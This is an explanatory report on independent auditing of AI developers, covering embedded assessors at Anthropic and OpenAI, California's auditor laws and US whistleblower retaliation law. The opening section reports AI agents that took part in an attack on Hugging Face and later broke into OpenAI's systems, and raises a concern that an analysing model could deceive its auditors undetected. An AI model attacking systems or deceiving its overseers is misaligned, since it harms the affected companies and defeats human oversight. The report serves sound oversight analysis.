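The team could not read everything themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that the team did not catch for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. The team saw no sign that it had lied but were not confident they would have noticed. An auditor who relies, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, on AI summaries of sensitive material could have the same difficulty.

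The other 95% or so of the agents were copies of an unreleased model that the team could not run, and OpenAI said its own researchers had lost access to it too. The team could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also ruled out examining how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behavior, whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, and how OpenAI planned to fix the problem.

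Readers know about these gaps because the agreement let the team describe its scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 and removed some details of how the unreleased model was trained and used. The team stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. The report is strong evidence about what the agents did in one week of July, but it cannot show whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

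### Assessors inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman each promised to bring in "embedded" assessors, who work inside a company for a longer period. No law required this. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI announced agreements with four research organizations on November 16. The table relies on quotes and descriptions of the companies' and assessors' announcements from news outlets and commentators.

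| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company computers, office space and internal tools, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and staff whom OpenAI has approved |
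| METR at OpenAI | Unintended behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Samples of model versions, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for unintended behavior | Six weeks, with selected models, tests, results and safety documents, and approved researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

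Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team much as they would with a colleague who works on risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

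These terms apply to only some of Anthropic's assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of assessors, with METR alone in the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's terms for Apollo are more restrictive about conversations with staff. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary that reproduces many of the terms, Apollo explains that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for them just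 because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only in-house. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), says OpenAI can also request publication delays.

OpenAI gives assessors far less than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That could easily discourage someone with a serious concern. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff,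 that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Within the chosen training run, though, METR can set its own priorities. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments as a first step but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. This is a large omission because SB 53 makes OpenAI's framework legally binding.

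### What Anthropic's promise not to veto was worth

METR published a report on Anthropic on November 5, after staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company studying how fast it was improving its models. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic again gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

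Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing this politically awkward conclusion, which came less than two months after Amodei called for slower AI progress. But METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public has to take much of the estimate on trust. METR was free to disclose this limitation.

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares that version with Anthropic's public statement that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested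 that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate but left out important uncertainty, and readers who had only the public version could not have known this.

### Leaks, secrets and goodwill

Companies worry that an assessor who works with several of them could carry secrets to a rival. An assessor that holds the secrets of several leading developers is also an obvious target for attackers. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

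Precautions can reduce this risk. During the monitoring exercise at OpenAI, the researchers had escorts and used company devices that never left the building. At Anthropic, the METR team cannot share its work even with METR colleagues who have other projects with the company, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture because of the risk of leaks, but says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. But an employee is less likely to speak frankly to an assessor who has an escort, and METR has asked developers to allow private interviews.

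Commercial secrecy is a harder problem, because the details a company most wants to protect may be the ones an assessor needs. NDTV reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what assessors could publish, though Anthropic became more open as talks went on. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. People with the power to act on the evidence would then see it, but the public would still have to trust their judgment.

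Outside teams may also be too small. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners who follow processes established over decades, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell still preferred the arrangement to having none. Bank examiners also have more power, because they answer to a regulator and do not need the bank's invitation.

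The most serious of these objections is that assessors depend on the company's goodwill, and refusing payment does not change that. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, so it is unlikely to need a developer's fees, but it still needs the developer to give it access. Wijk and colleagues admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting future investigators affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Their candor and their unflattering findings about OpenAI's agents are good reasons to believe them. Still, the need for goodwill may affect an assessment's scope more than its findings, because an assessor can refuse to change a conclusion but has to accept the company's limits on what it may examine.

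Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. The autumn agreements show why such terms would help. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for slightly better access after Altman had promised it to them.

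## Laws on who may audit an AI developer

A developer that negotiates with one auditor over access can also go to another that asks for less. Suppose the company that made the virology promise invites two bids for an audit. One auditor wants to rerun the test with the model's safeguards off. The other would read the company's records and interview two managers, and the company hires that one. The audit may be honest, but it is less likely to find a problem, and its readers will not know about the rejected bid. The losing auditor has a reason to ask for less access next year. If the company pays for the audit, the winner also has a reason to please the company.

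Even auditors who refuse fees face pressure from AI companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that they can keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists complains that AI safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is overstated, since government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test some models. The federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and provide funding.

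California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. They regulate the auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

### Registration under AB 1405

The final text of the first law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applies to a *covered AI audit*, which examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

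An audit of whether a large developer follows its safety framework would seem to count, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow it. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably would not have counted, because it did not examine whether OpenAI had the controls the law required.

To register under AB 1405, auditors give the agency their business details, their certifications, a list of the California laws under which they conduct audits, and a procedure that names the standards they apply. They may black out trade secrets in the procedure. The agency publishes what they provide, with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditors. AB 1405 requires auditors to put competent people on each audit, but it does not require the agency to check the auditors' competence before registering them.

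The rules on independence are stricter. An auditor may not take on a covered audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count. It is less clear how the agency would treat METR's free use of models.

Auditors also cannot review their own work. A firm that had helped design OpenAI's monitoring system could not later audit it, even if that firm understood the system best. This rule could affect Goodfire, which is helping OpenAI's researchers fix problems in their models.

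Someone who had a material role at the developer in the matter under audit must wait 12 months after leaving before joining the audit. The bar applies to the individual, so the audit firm can send a colleague. AB 1405 is more lenient about moves from the auditor to the developer. Auditors may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job at the developer while working on the audit, but they can take one as soon as it ends. Earlier versions of the bill would have made them wait 12 months. Without that wait, an auditor who hopes to join the developer soon after the audit may hesitate to write a harsh report about it.

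The report itself must cover:

- the scope, the results and the documents needed to support them
- measures that would address each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the developer followed its own internal safety standards, so far as they fall within the audit's scope
- anything in scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access

The auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit complied with the law. These requirements would make it harder to hide a refused request or an unfinished test from anyone who sees the report. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, so the Attorney General might never learn that an auditor had found a developer in breach of its safety framework. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, so the evidence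 should at least exist if an investigator or a court later demands it.

If an auditor breaks the rules, anyone can complain to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates them. AB 1405 requires other auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available," which leaves open the possibility that some audits have none.

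The Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, opposed the bill in *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee. TechCA, another industry association, also opposed it. Supporters included Oakland Privacy and Transparency Coalition.ai. In its analysis, a California Senate committee credited the bill with clear guidelines for audits and rules to prevent conflicts of interest and misconduct.

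The bill changed after that dispute in ways that both helped and hurt the industry. The 2025 versions would have required auditors to enroll from January 2027, two years earlier than the final law does. But one of those versions, which a California Assembly committee analyzed, covered only audits that a state statute required, while the final law also covers audits a company chooses to commission, if they examine the controls it needs to comply with state law.

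### Voluntary designation under SB 813

The second law creates a higher, optional grade of auditor. An *independent verification organization* (IVO) is an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit their qualifications, their proposed tests and methods, and documents that let the agency verify their claims. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical experts and are free from the control of the companies they assess.

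An IVO may accept payment from a developer at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. A developer therefore cannot pay a bonus for a favorable report, but an IVO could still hope that such a report will get it hired again.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation, taking into account misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on changes in its governance and funding that bear on its independence. The report does not have to include what the IVO found at any developer.

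The first version of SB 813 to address AI would have let the Attorney General designate private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could have defeated the lawsuit with an *affirmative defense*, by proving that the model was certified at the time. Legislators later weakened this to a *rebuttable presumption*, under which a court would have assumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

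The final law gives developers much less. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt a developer that ignored a deficiency listed in the auditor's report, because an injured person's lawyer would want to show that report to the jury.

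Under SB 813, no one has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo a covered audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. Legal protection can be a useful incentive in a voluntary scheme like this, because a company that gains nothing from an audit may not bother with one. But if a certificate can defeat a lawsuit, developers have a strong reason to seek a lenient certifier. The bill's final wording reduces that danger, but it also removes much of a developer's reason to volunteer.

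Legislators made other large changes late in the process. The version that a California Assembly committee analyzed before the August amendments would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The final law has no commission. Instead, the agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the Legislature. The earlier version also defined covered audits to include both checks of legal compliance and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final definition mentions only the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

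### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

On September 18, nine days after the two bills became law, Newsom told the agency to work faster. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires it to publish the criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, instead of January 1, 2028, and to open the registry of auditors by December 1, 2027, instead of January 1, 2029. The order does not change when registration becomes compulsory, so auditors should have 13 months to register before they have to.

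Newsom also asked for recommendations by November 16 on stronger laws. He asked whether large frontier developers should have to let IVOs work on site, which IVOs now need an invitation to do, and whether IVOs should verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires.

The agency published its recommendations in a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 16, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Newsom announced it two days later. Four outside experts advised the agency, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. Under the proposals, as summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would have to undergo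 independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

IVOs would need a license under this plan. They would turn the state's standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the license of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters reports that the experts also want California to consider having officials assign auditors to companies, which would prevent companies from choosing the more lenient auditor. Companies would apparently still pay the auditors, since another recommendation is a surcharge on audit fees to fund a public computing project.

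State assignment has its own risk, because auditors may want to please the officials they depend on for work. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had begun receiving informal reports from officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a supposedly independent Commerce Department division involved in federal AI testing. The arrangement raised concerns about the center's independence. A licensing agency would need protection from political pressure as well as from the companies.

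The report also recommends a power to shut down a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could challenge a shutdown order in court, but it would apply in the meantime. An IVO with continuous access might be the first outsider to have such evidence.

None of this is law. The Legislature returns on December 7, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January. Becerra has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the statement CalMatters quotes does not mention audits. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report on issues such as independent evaluation, but did not endorse a particular rule. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that the political conditions are good because Democrats hold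 more than two-thirds of both houses. He thinks a court challenge is a bigger risk than Congress overriding California's rules.

The table compares California's laws and proposals with the voluntary assessments already under way.

| Arrangement | Is an audit compulsory? | Who approves the auditor? | Who pays? | What becomes public? | What follows a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 (enacted) | No | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | The company may pay reasonable fees | The auditor's registration details, but not necessarily the report | The auditor suggests remedies to the company, with no duty to tell the state |
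| SB 813 (enacted) | No | The Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | The company may pay market rates that do not depend on the result | The criteria for IVOs, but not necessarily their findings | No automatic penalty, though the audit may matter in a lawsuit |
| November recommendations (not law) | Yes | The state would license IVOs and might assign them | Apparently the company, with a surcharge | Regulators would get unredacted findings, whether or not the public did | The state could order a shutdown in an emergency |
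| METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI (voluntary) | No | The company invites METR | METR usually takes no fee but accepts free use of models | METR's reports, after redactions | The company decides what to change |

### Compulsory audits in Illinois and proposals in Washington

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. California is still only considering compulsory audits, so a developer can avoid the state's rules on covered audits by never commissioning one.

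The Illinois and California laws may not align. The Illinois duty begins a year before registration becomes compulsory in California. It is also unclear whether an audit done only to satisfy Illinois law would count as a covered audit in California. AB 1405 refers to "state law," but it calls for auditors to list the California laws under which they work, which suggests that legislators meant only California law. One audit might still serve both states, because SB 813 directs the agency to avoid duplication and accept substantially similar audits where practicable, if they meet its requirements.

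A law can require an audit without specifying who chooses the auditor. A company that would rather not be audited has an especially strong reason to look for a lenient auditor. Rules on auditor independence therefore matter more when audits are compulsory, and so does the state's willingness to remove a bad auditor.

At the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 is voluntary. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that joining the accord committed it to independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI also said its agreements with its four embedded assessors were partly meant to support that commitment, so a company can apparently meet the accord's terms with assessments as narrow as those.

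The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had circulated a draft federal bill under which evaluators would need no license. The government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. California's experts would instead have the shutdown come first and a court review it afterwards. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, but the company said it would rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough.

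The FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill with its own audit provisions, was reportedly reworked in November, so older summaries may be out of date. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House, so they would need many Republicans to join them.

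## How a retaliation claim works in finance, aviation, nuclear power and workplace safety

A company can hide a broken promise from an auditor more easily than from its own staff. But an employee who reports it may need a law to protect her job, and Congress has passed such laws one industry at a time. Five of them, all older than the AI laws of 2025 and 2026, show how much depends on the details:

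- Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers reports of fraud at publicly traded companies.
- Section 21F(h) of the Securities Exchange Act, which the Dodd-Frank Act added in 2010, covers reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).
- AIR21, an aviation law from 2000, covers reports about air safety.
- Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which dates from 1978, covers nuclear safety.
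- Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covers safety at work.

Dodd-Frank claims go straight to court. The other four go to the Labor Department, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates. An employee who fails at any step usually loses, even if the danger she reported was serious.

### Which employers the laws cover

Section 11(c) covers the most people. It applies to any business that affects interstate commerce, though not to most government employers, according to an OSHA fact sheet from the Vermont Department of Labor. Under the U.S. Code, the nuclear law covers only companies that hold or seek a nuclear license, their contractors, some federal contractors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy.

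AIR21 originally covered airlines and their contractors. In December 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Congress extended it to manufacturers. The current law also covers manufacturers' contractors, subcontractors and suppliers.

Sarbanes-Oxley was less clear about contractors. OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* reproduces the text, which bars a publicly traded company and any "contractor, subcontractor, or agent" of one from retaliating against "an employee." That could mean only the public company's employees, including those a contractor retaliates against, or it could also cover the contractor's own employees.

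In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects the employees of a public company's private contractors. The two plaintiffs had worked for private firms that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds filed reports with the SEC but had no employees, so a law that protected only the funds' own staff would have protected nobody. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that a babysitter could now bring a federal case against a parent who worked for a public company. The majority did not decide exactly how far the protection extends.

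Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a public company, so Sarbanes-Oxley covers its employees. An AI developer that is not publicly traded may be covered only if it has to file reports with the SEC or works as a contractor for a company that does. For a contractor, a court would have to decide whether *Lawson* applied to the work.

### What employees can report, and to whom

Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, and of violations of SEC rules or federal law on fraud against shareholders. In the earlier example, an engineer's company stopped a biological test early but wrote that it had finished. She may have a claim if the company is publicly traded and she reasonably believed that the false statement defrauded investors. The model's danger alone would not give her one. Section 11(c) would not help her either, because it covers hazards to workers, not a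 product's risks to the public.

An employee who reports fraud does not have to be right about it, because Sarbanes-Oxley requires only that she "reasonably believes" the conduct to be a violation. The aviation and nuclear laws do not mention belief, but they protect reports of "alleged" violations. AIR21, the aviation law, also covers an employee who is about to make a report, if the employer knows about it, so a company cannot avoid the law by retaliating before the report is made.

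The nuclear law also protects employees who refuse to do something illegal, as long as they have told the employer why it is illegal. Congress added this protection in 1992, when it also made clear that telling the employer about an alleged violation counts as a protected report.

The aviation and nuclear laws do not protect an employee who deliberately breaks a safety requirement without instructions from the employer.

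Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee can report to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, to Congress, to a supervisor or to someone at the company with authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or state officials. AIR21 covers reports to the employer or the federal government. The nuclear law covers reports to the employer, testimony to Congress and taking part in official proceedings. Under section 11(c), employees can complain to OSHA or raise a concern with their employer.

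Dodd-Frank is the strictest about who must receive the report. It defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a violation of securities law "to the Commission," meaning the SEC. But a later clause protects any disclosure that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, including a report to a supervisor. Employees argued that this clause protected them even if they had not gone to the SEC.

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. Paul Somers, a vice president at a real estate company, had reported suspected violations to senior management, and the company dismissed him before he reported anything to the SEC. The court held that the definition applied throughout, so Dodd-Frank did not protect him. He could not use Sarbanes-Oxley either, because he had missed its filing deadline.

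After *Digital Realty*, an employee who wants Dodd-Frank's protection has to report the problem to the SEC before the company retaliates. If she does, the law can also protect her from retaliation for what she tells her manager. This gives employees a reason to contact the government before the company has had a chance to fix the problem.

The five laws differ less on what counts as retaliation. All forbid dismissal and other discrimination at work, and Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank also name demotion, suspension, threats and harassment.

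### What the employee has to prove

Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for making a report. They usually give another reason, which may be partly true. The hardest question in many retaliation cases is therefore how to rule when the employer had more than one reason.

Sarbanes-Oxley, AIR21 and the nuclear law use the *contributing-factor test*. The employee must first show, by a *preponderance of the evidence*, that her report played some part in the employer's action. This means showing that it is more likely than not. If she succeeds, the employer can still win by showing, by *clear and convincing evidence*, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Courts do not give this much higher standard an exact percentage, but they often describe it as "highly probable".

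This arrangement makes sense because the employer knows why it acted and holds most of the records. The employee usually has to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as the order of events.

The texts of Dodd-Frank and section 11(c) do not include this test. Both forbid retaliation "because" of protected conduct, which leaves more for courts and officials to interpret. The Labor Department reads section 11(c) as requiring *but-for causation*, meaning the worker must show that she would have kept her job if she had not complained.

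### An engineer dismissed after three weeks

Suppose an engineer at an aircraft manufacturer emails her manager that a supplier's bolts do not meet a federal safety standard. Three weeks later, the company dismisses her for poor performance.

The company has some evidence, since she missed two deadlines in the six months before her email and her manager complained in writing about one of them. But her last annual review was good, the manager first suggested dismissing her four days after the email, and a colleague who missed three deadlines kept his job.

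Under AIR21, she first has to show that her email contributed to the dismissal. Her manager knew about the email and proposed dismissing her within days, despite a good review. She could probably meet this standard even if the missed deadlines were also a real reason. She does not have to show that they were an excuse or that the email was the main reason.

The company then has to show that it would have dismissed her even if she had never sent the email. Showing that it could lawfully have dismissed her for missing deadlines is not enough. The company still employs the colleague who missed three deadlines, and his case is close to hers without the email.

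Suppose the judge finds that the email played some part, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her without it. She wins under the contributing-factor test, because 60% is well short of the clear and convincing evidence the company needs. But she loses under the but-for test, which requires her to show that she would probably have kept her job without the email, because the judge puts that chance at only 40%.

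Under the contributing-factor test, an employer can still lawfully dismiss someone who has made a report. If the manager had signed the dismissal papers a week before the email, the email could not have contributed to the decision. The company might also win if it had a record of dismissing everyone who missed two deadlines. Records from before the report are therefore useful to both sides, and an engineer who keeps copies of her reviews will be better prepared.

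Timing alone might not be enough for her to win. A separate law for federal employees lets them prove that a report was a contributing factor by showing that the official knew about it and acted within a reasonable time afterwards. In a 2025 ruling on the long-disputed meaning of the contributing-factor test, a federal appeals court pointed out that Sarbanes-Oxley has no such rule.

### The case of Trevor Murray

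Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the Swiss bank UBS, where he wrote reports for clients about bonds backed by commercial mortgages. SEC rules required him to work independently of the bank's traders. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two traders were pressing him to write reports that supported their business. The supervisor told him to keep the traders happy.

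The supervisor had recently given Murray a strong review. But after Murray's first report, and two days before his second, the supervisor suggested dismissing him or moving him to the trading desk. The desk would not take him, and UBS dismissed him less than four weeks after the second report.

A jury found for Murray in 2017 under Sarbanes-Oxley. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the verdict in 2022 because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray needed to prove retaliatory intent. UBS had argued that no evidence showed the supervisor felt any hostility toward him.

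In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) explains that an employer can break the law without any ill will toward the employee. A manager who likes an engineer, but dismisses her to keep an important client happy after she reports a problem, has still treated her worse because of her report. Showing hostility is one way to prove that a report contributed to a dismissal, but not the only way.

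UBS and its supporters warned that employers would now be liable for legitimate decisions. The court replied that an employer could defend itself by showing it would have done the same thing anyway. It acknowledged that the contributing-factor test protects employers less than the "motivating factor" test used in other employment laws, but held that Congress had chosen it deliberately. Justice Samuel Alito added in a separate opinion that an employee must still show that the employer intended to discriminate, though not that it was hostile.

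The ruling did not restore Murray's award, because UBS had also objected to the jury instructions. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of the three judges on the Second Circuit panel held that this was too broad. They thought a juror might have found UBS liable because whistleblowing tends to get people dismissed, without deciding whether it had helped to get Murray dismissed. They also thought that "in any way" could include effects that did not make dismissal more likely. For example, a company that had already decided to dismiss a whistleblower for other reasons might consult a lawyer first because of the whistleblower's report.

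Judge Myrna Pérez dissented. She thought no reasonable juror would have read the instruction that way, especially since neither side had argued at trial that a general tendency was enough. The disputed phrase was six words in more than 5,700 words of instructions. Her account of how juries behave is persuasive, but the trial judge had called the case one of the closest she had ever seen, and the majority would not assume that the wording made no difference.

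Murray lost his $903,300 award and $1.77 million for legal bills (Insurance Journal, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time in November 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). A judge ordered a full retrial in February 2026. The two sides settled in March 2026, about 14 years after Murray first sued (Bloomberg Law, *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower*, 2026).

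Employees in other circuits may have an easier time. Murray cited decisions from ten other federal appeals courts that had used the broader phrase, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. The Second Circuit majority answered that none of those courts had considered whether the phrase was suitable for a jury, and that only three of the decisions concerned Sarbanes-Oxley. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement, so juries in New York and San Francisco could receive different instructions about the same firing.

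### Deadlines and kick-out rights

A worker has 30 days to file a claim under section 11(c), and someone busy looking for another job after a dismissal could easily miss this deadline. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) allows some exceptions, for instance if the employer misled the worker about why it dismissed her. The nuclear law also had a 30-day limit until 1992, when Congress raised it to 180 days. Sarbanes-Oxley allows 180 days too, and AIR21 allows 90.

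Dodd-Frank allows far more time to sue. An employee generally has six years from the retaliation, or three years from when she knew or should have known the important facts, with a limit of ten years.

After an employee files under AIR21, OSHA has 60 days to decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe her. If it decides in her favor, it must order the employer to reinstate her while the case continues, and the employer's objections do not suspend that order. Either side can request a Labor Department hearing, and the loser can then go to a federal appeals court. Sarbanes-Oxley claims follow the same procedure. Early reinstatement could be very valuable to someone with no income, but OSHA seldom finds in an employee's favor.

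A *kick-out right* lets the employee leave this process if it takes too long. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she can take her case to a federal court if the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, unless she caused the delay in bad faith. The court considers the case from the beginning, and either side can ask for a jury. The nuclear law has included a similar right since 2005, but the employee must wait a year.

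AIR21 has no kick-out right, so an aviation engineer has to wait for the Labor Department's decision, however long it takes. Under section 11(c), only the Secretary of Labor can take the case to court, according to OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act), Section 11(c)*. If OSHA dismisses the complaint, the worker can ask it to review the decision, but she cannot sue under that law even if the department still refuses to.

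### What the winner gets

All five laws allow reinstatement and back pay, the wages the employee would have earned. Sarbanes-Oxley adds interest, legal fees and compensation for other losses. The aviation and nuclear laws also provide compensatory damages and legal costs. Section 11(c) lets a court order "all appropriate relief" but does not list legal fees, perhaps because the government brings the case.

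Dodd-Frank doubles the back pay. If an engineer who earned $200,000 a year was out of work for two years before she won, she could receive $400,000 in back pay under Sarbanes-Oxley and $800,000 under Dodd-Frank, plus interest. Dodd-Frank also offers rewards for information, separate from compensation for retaliation. But unlike Dodd-Frank's retaliation section, Sarbanes-Oxley cancels any agreement made before the dispute that would force the employee into private arbitration.

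Under the aviation law, the Labor Department can also make an employee who files a frivolous or bad-faith complaint pay up to $1,000 toward the employer's legal fees. In 2024, Congress strengthened enforcement by letting the Federal Aviation Administration impose a civil penalty on employers that ignore an order.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley § 806 | Dodd-Frank § 21F(h) | AIR21 | Energy Reorganization Act § 211 | OSH Act § 11(c) |
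|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Public companies, other companies that must file SEC reports, and their contractors | Any employer of someone who qualifies as a whistleblower | Airlines, aircraft manufacturers, and their contractors and suppliers | Nuclear licensees and applicants, their contractors, and two federal agencies | Most private employers |
| Subject of the report | Listed frauds and violations of SEC rules | Violations of securities law | Violations of air safety rules | Violations of nuclear safety law | Safety and health at work |
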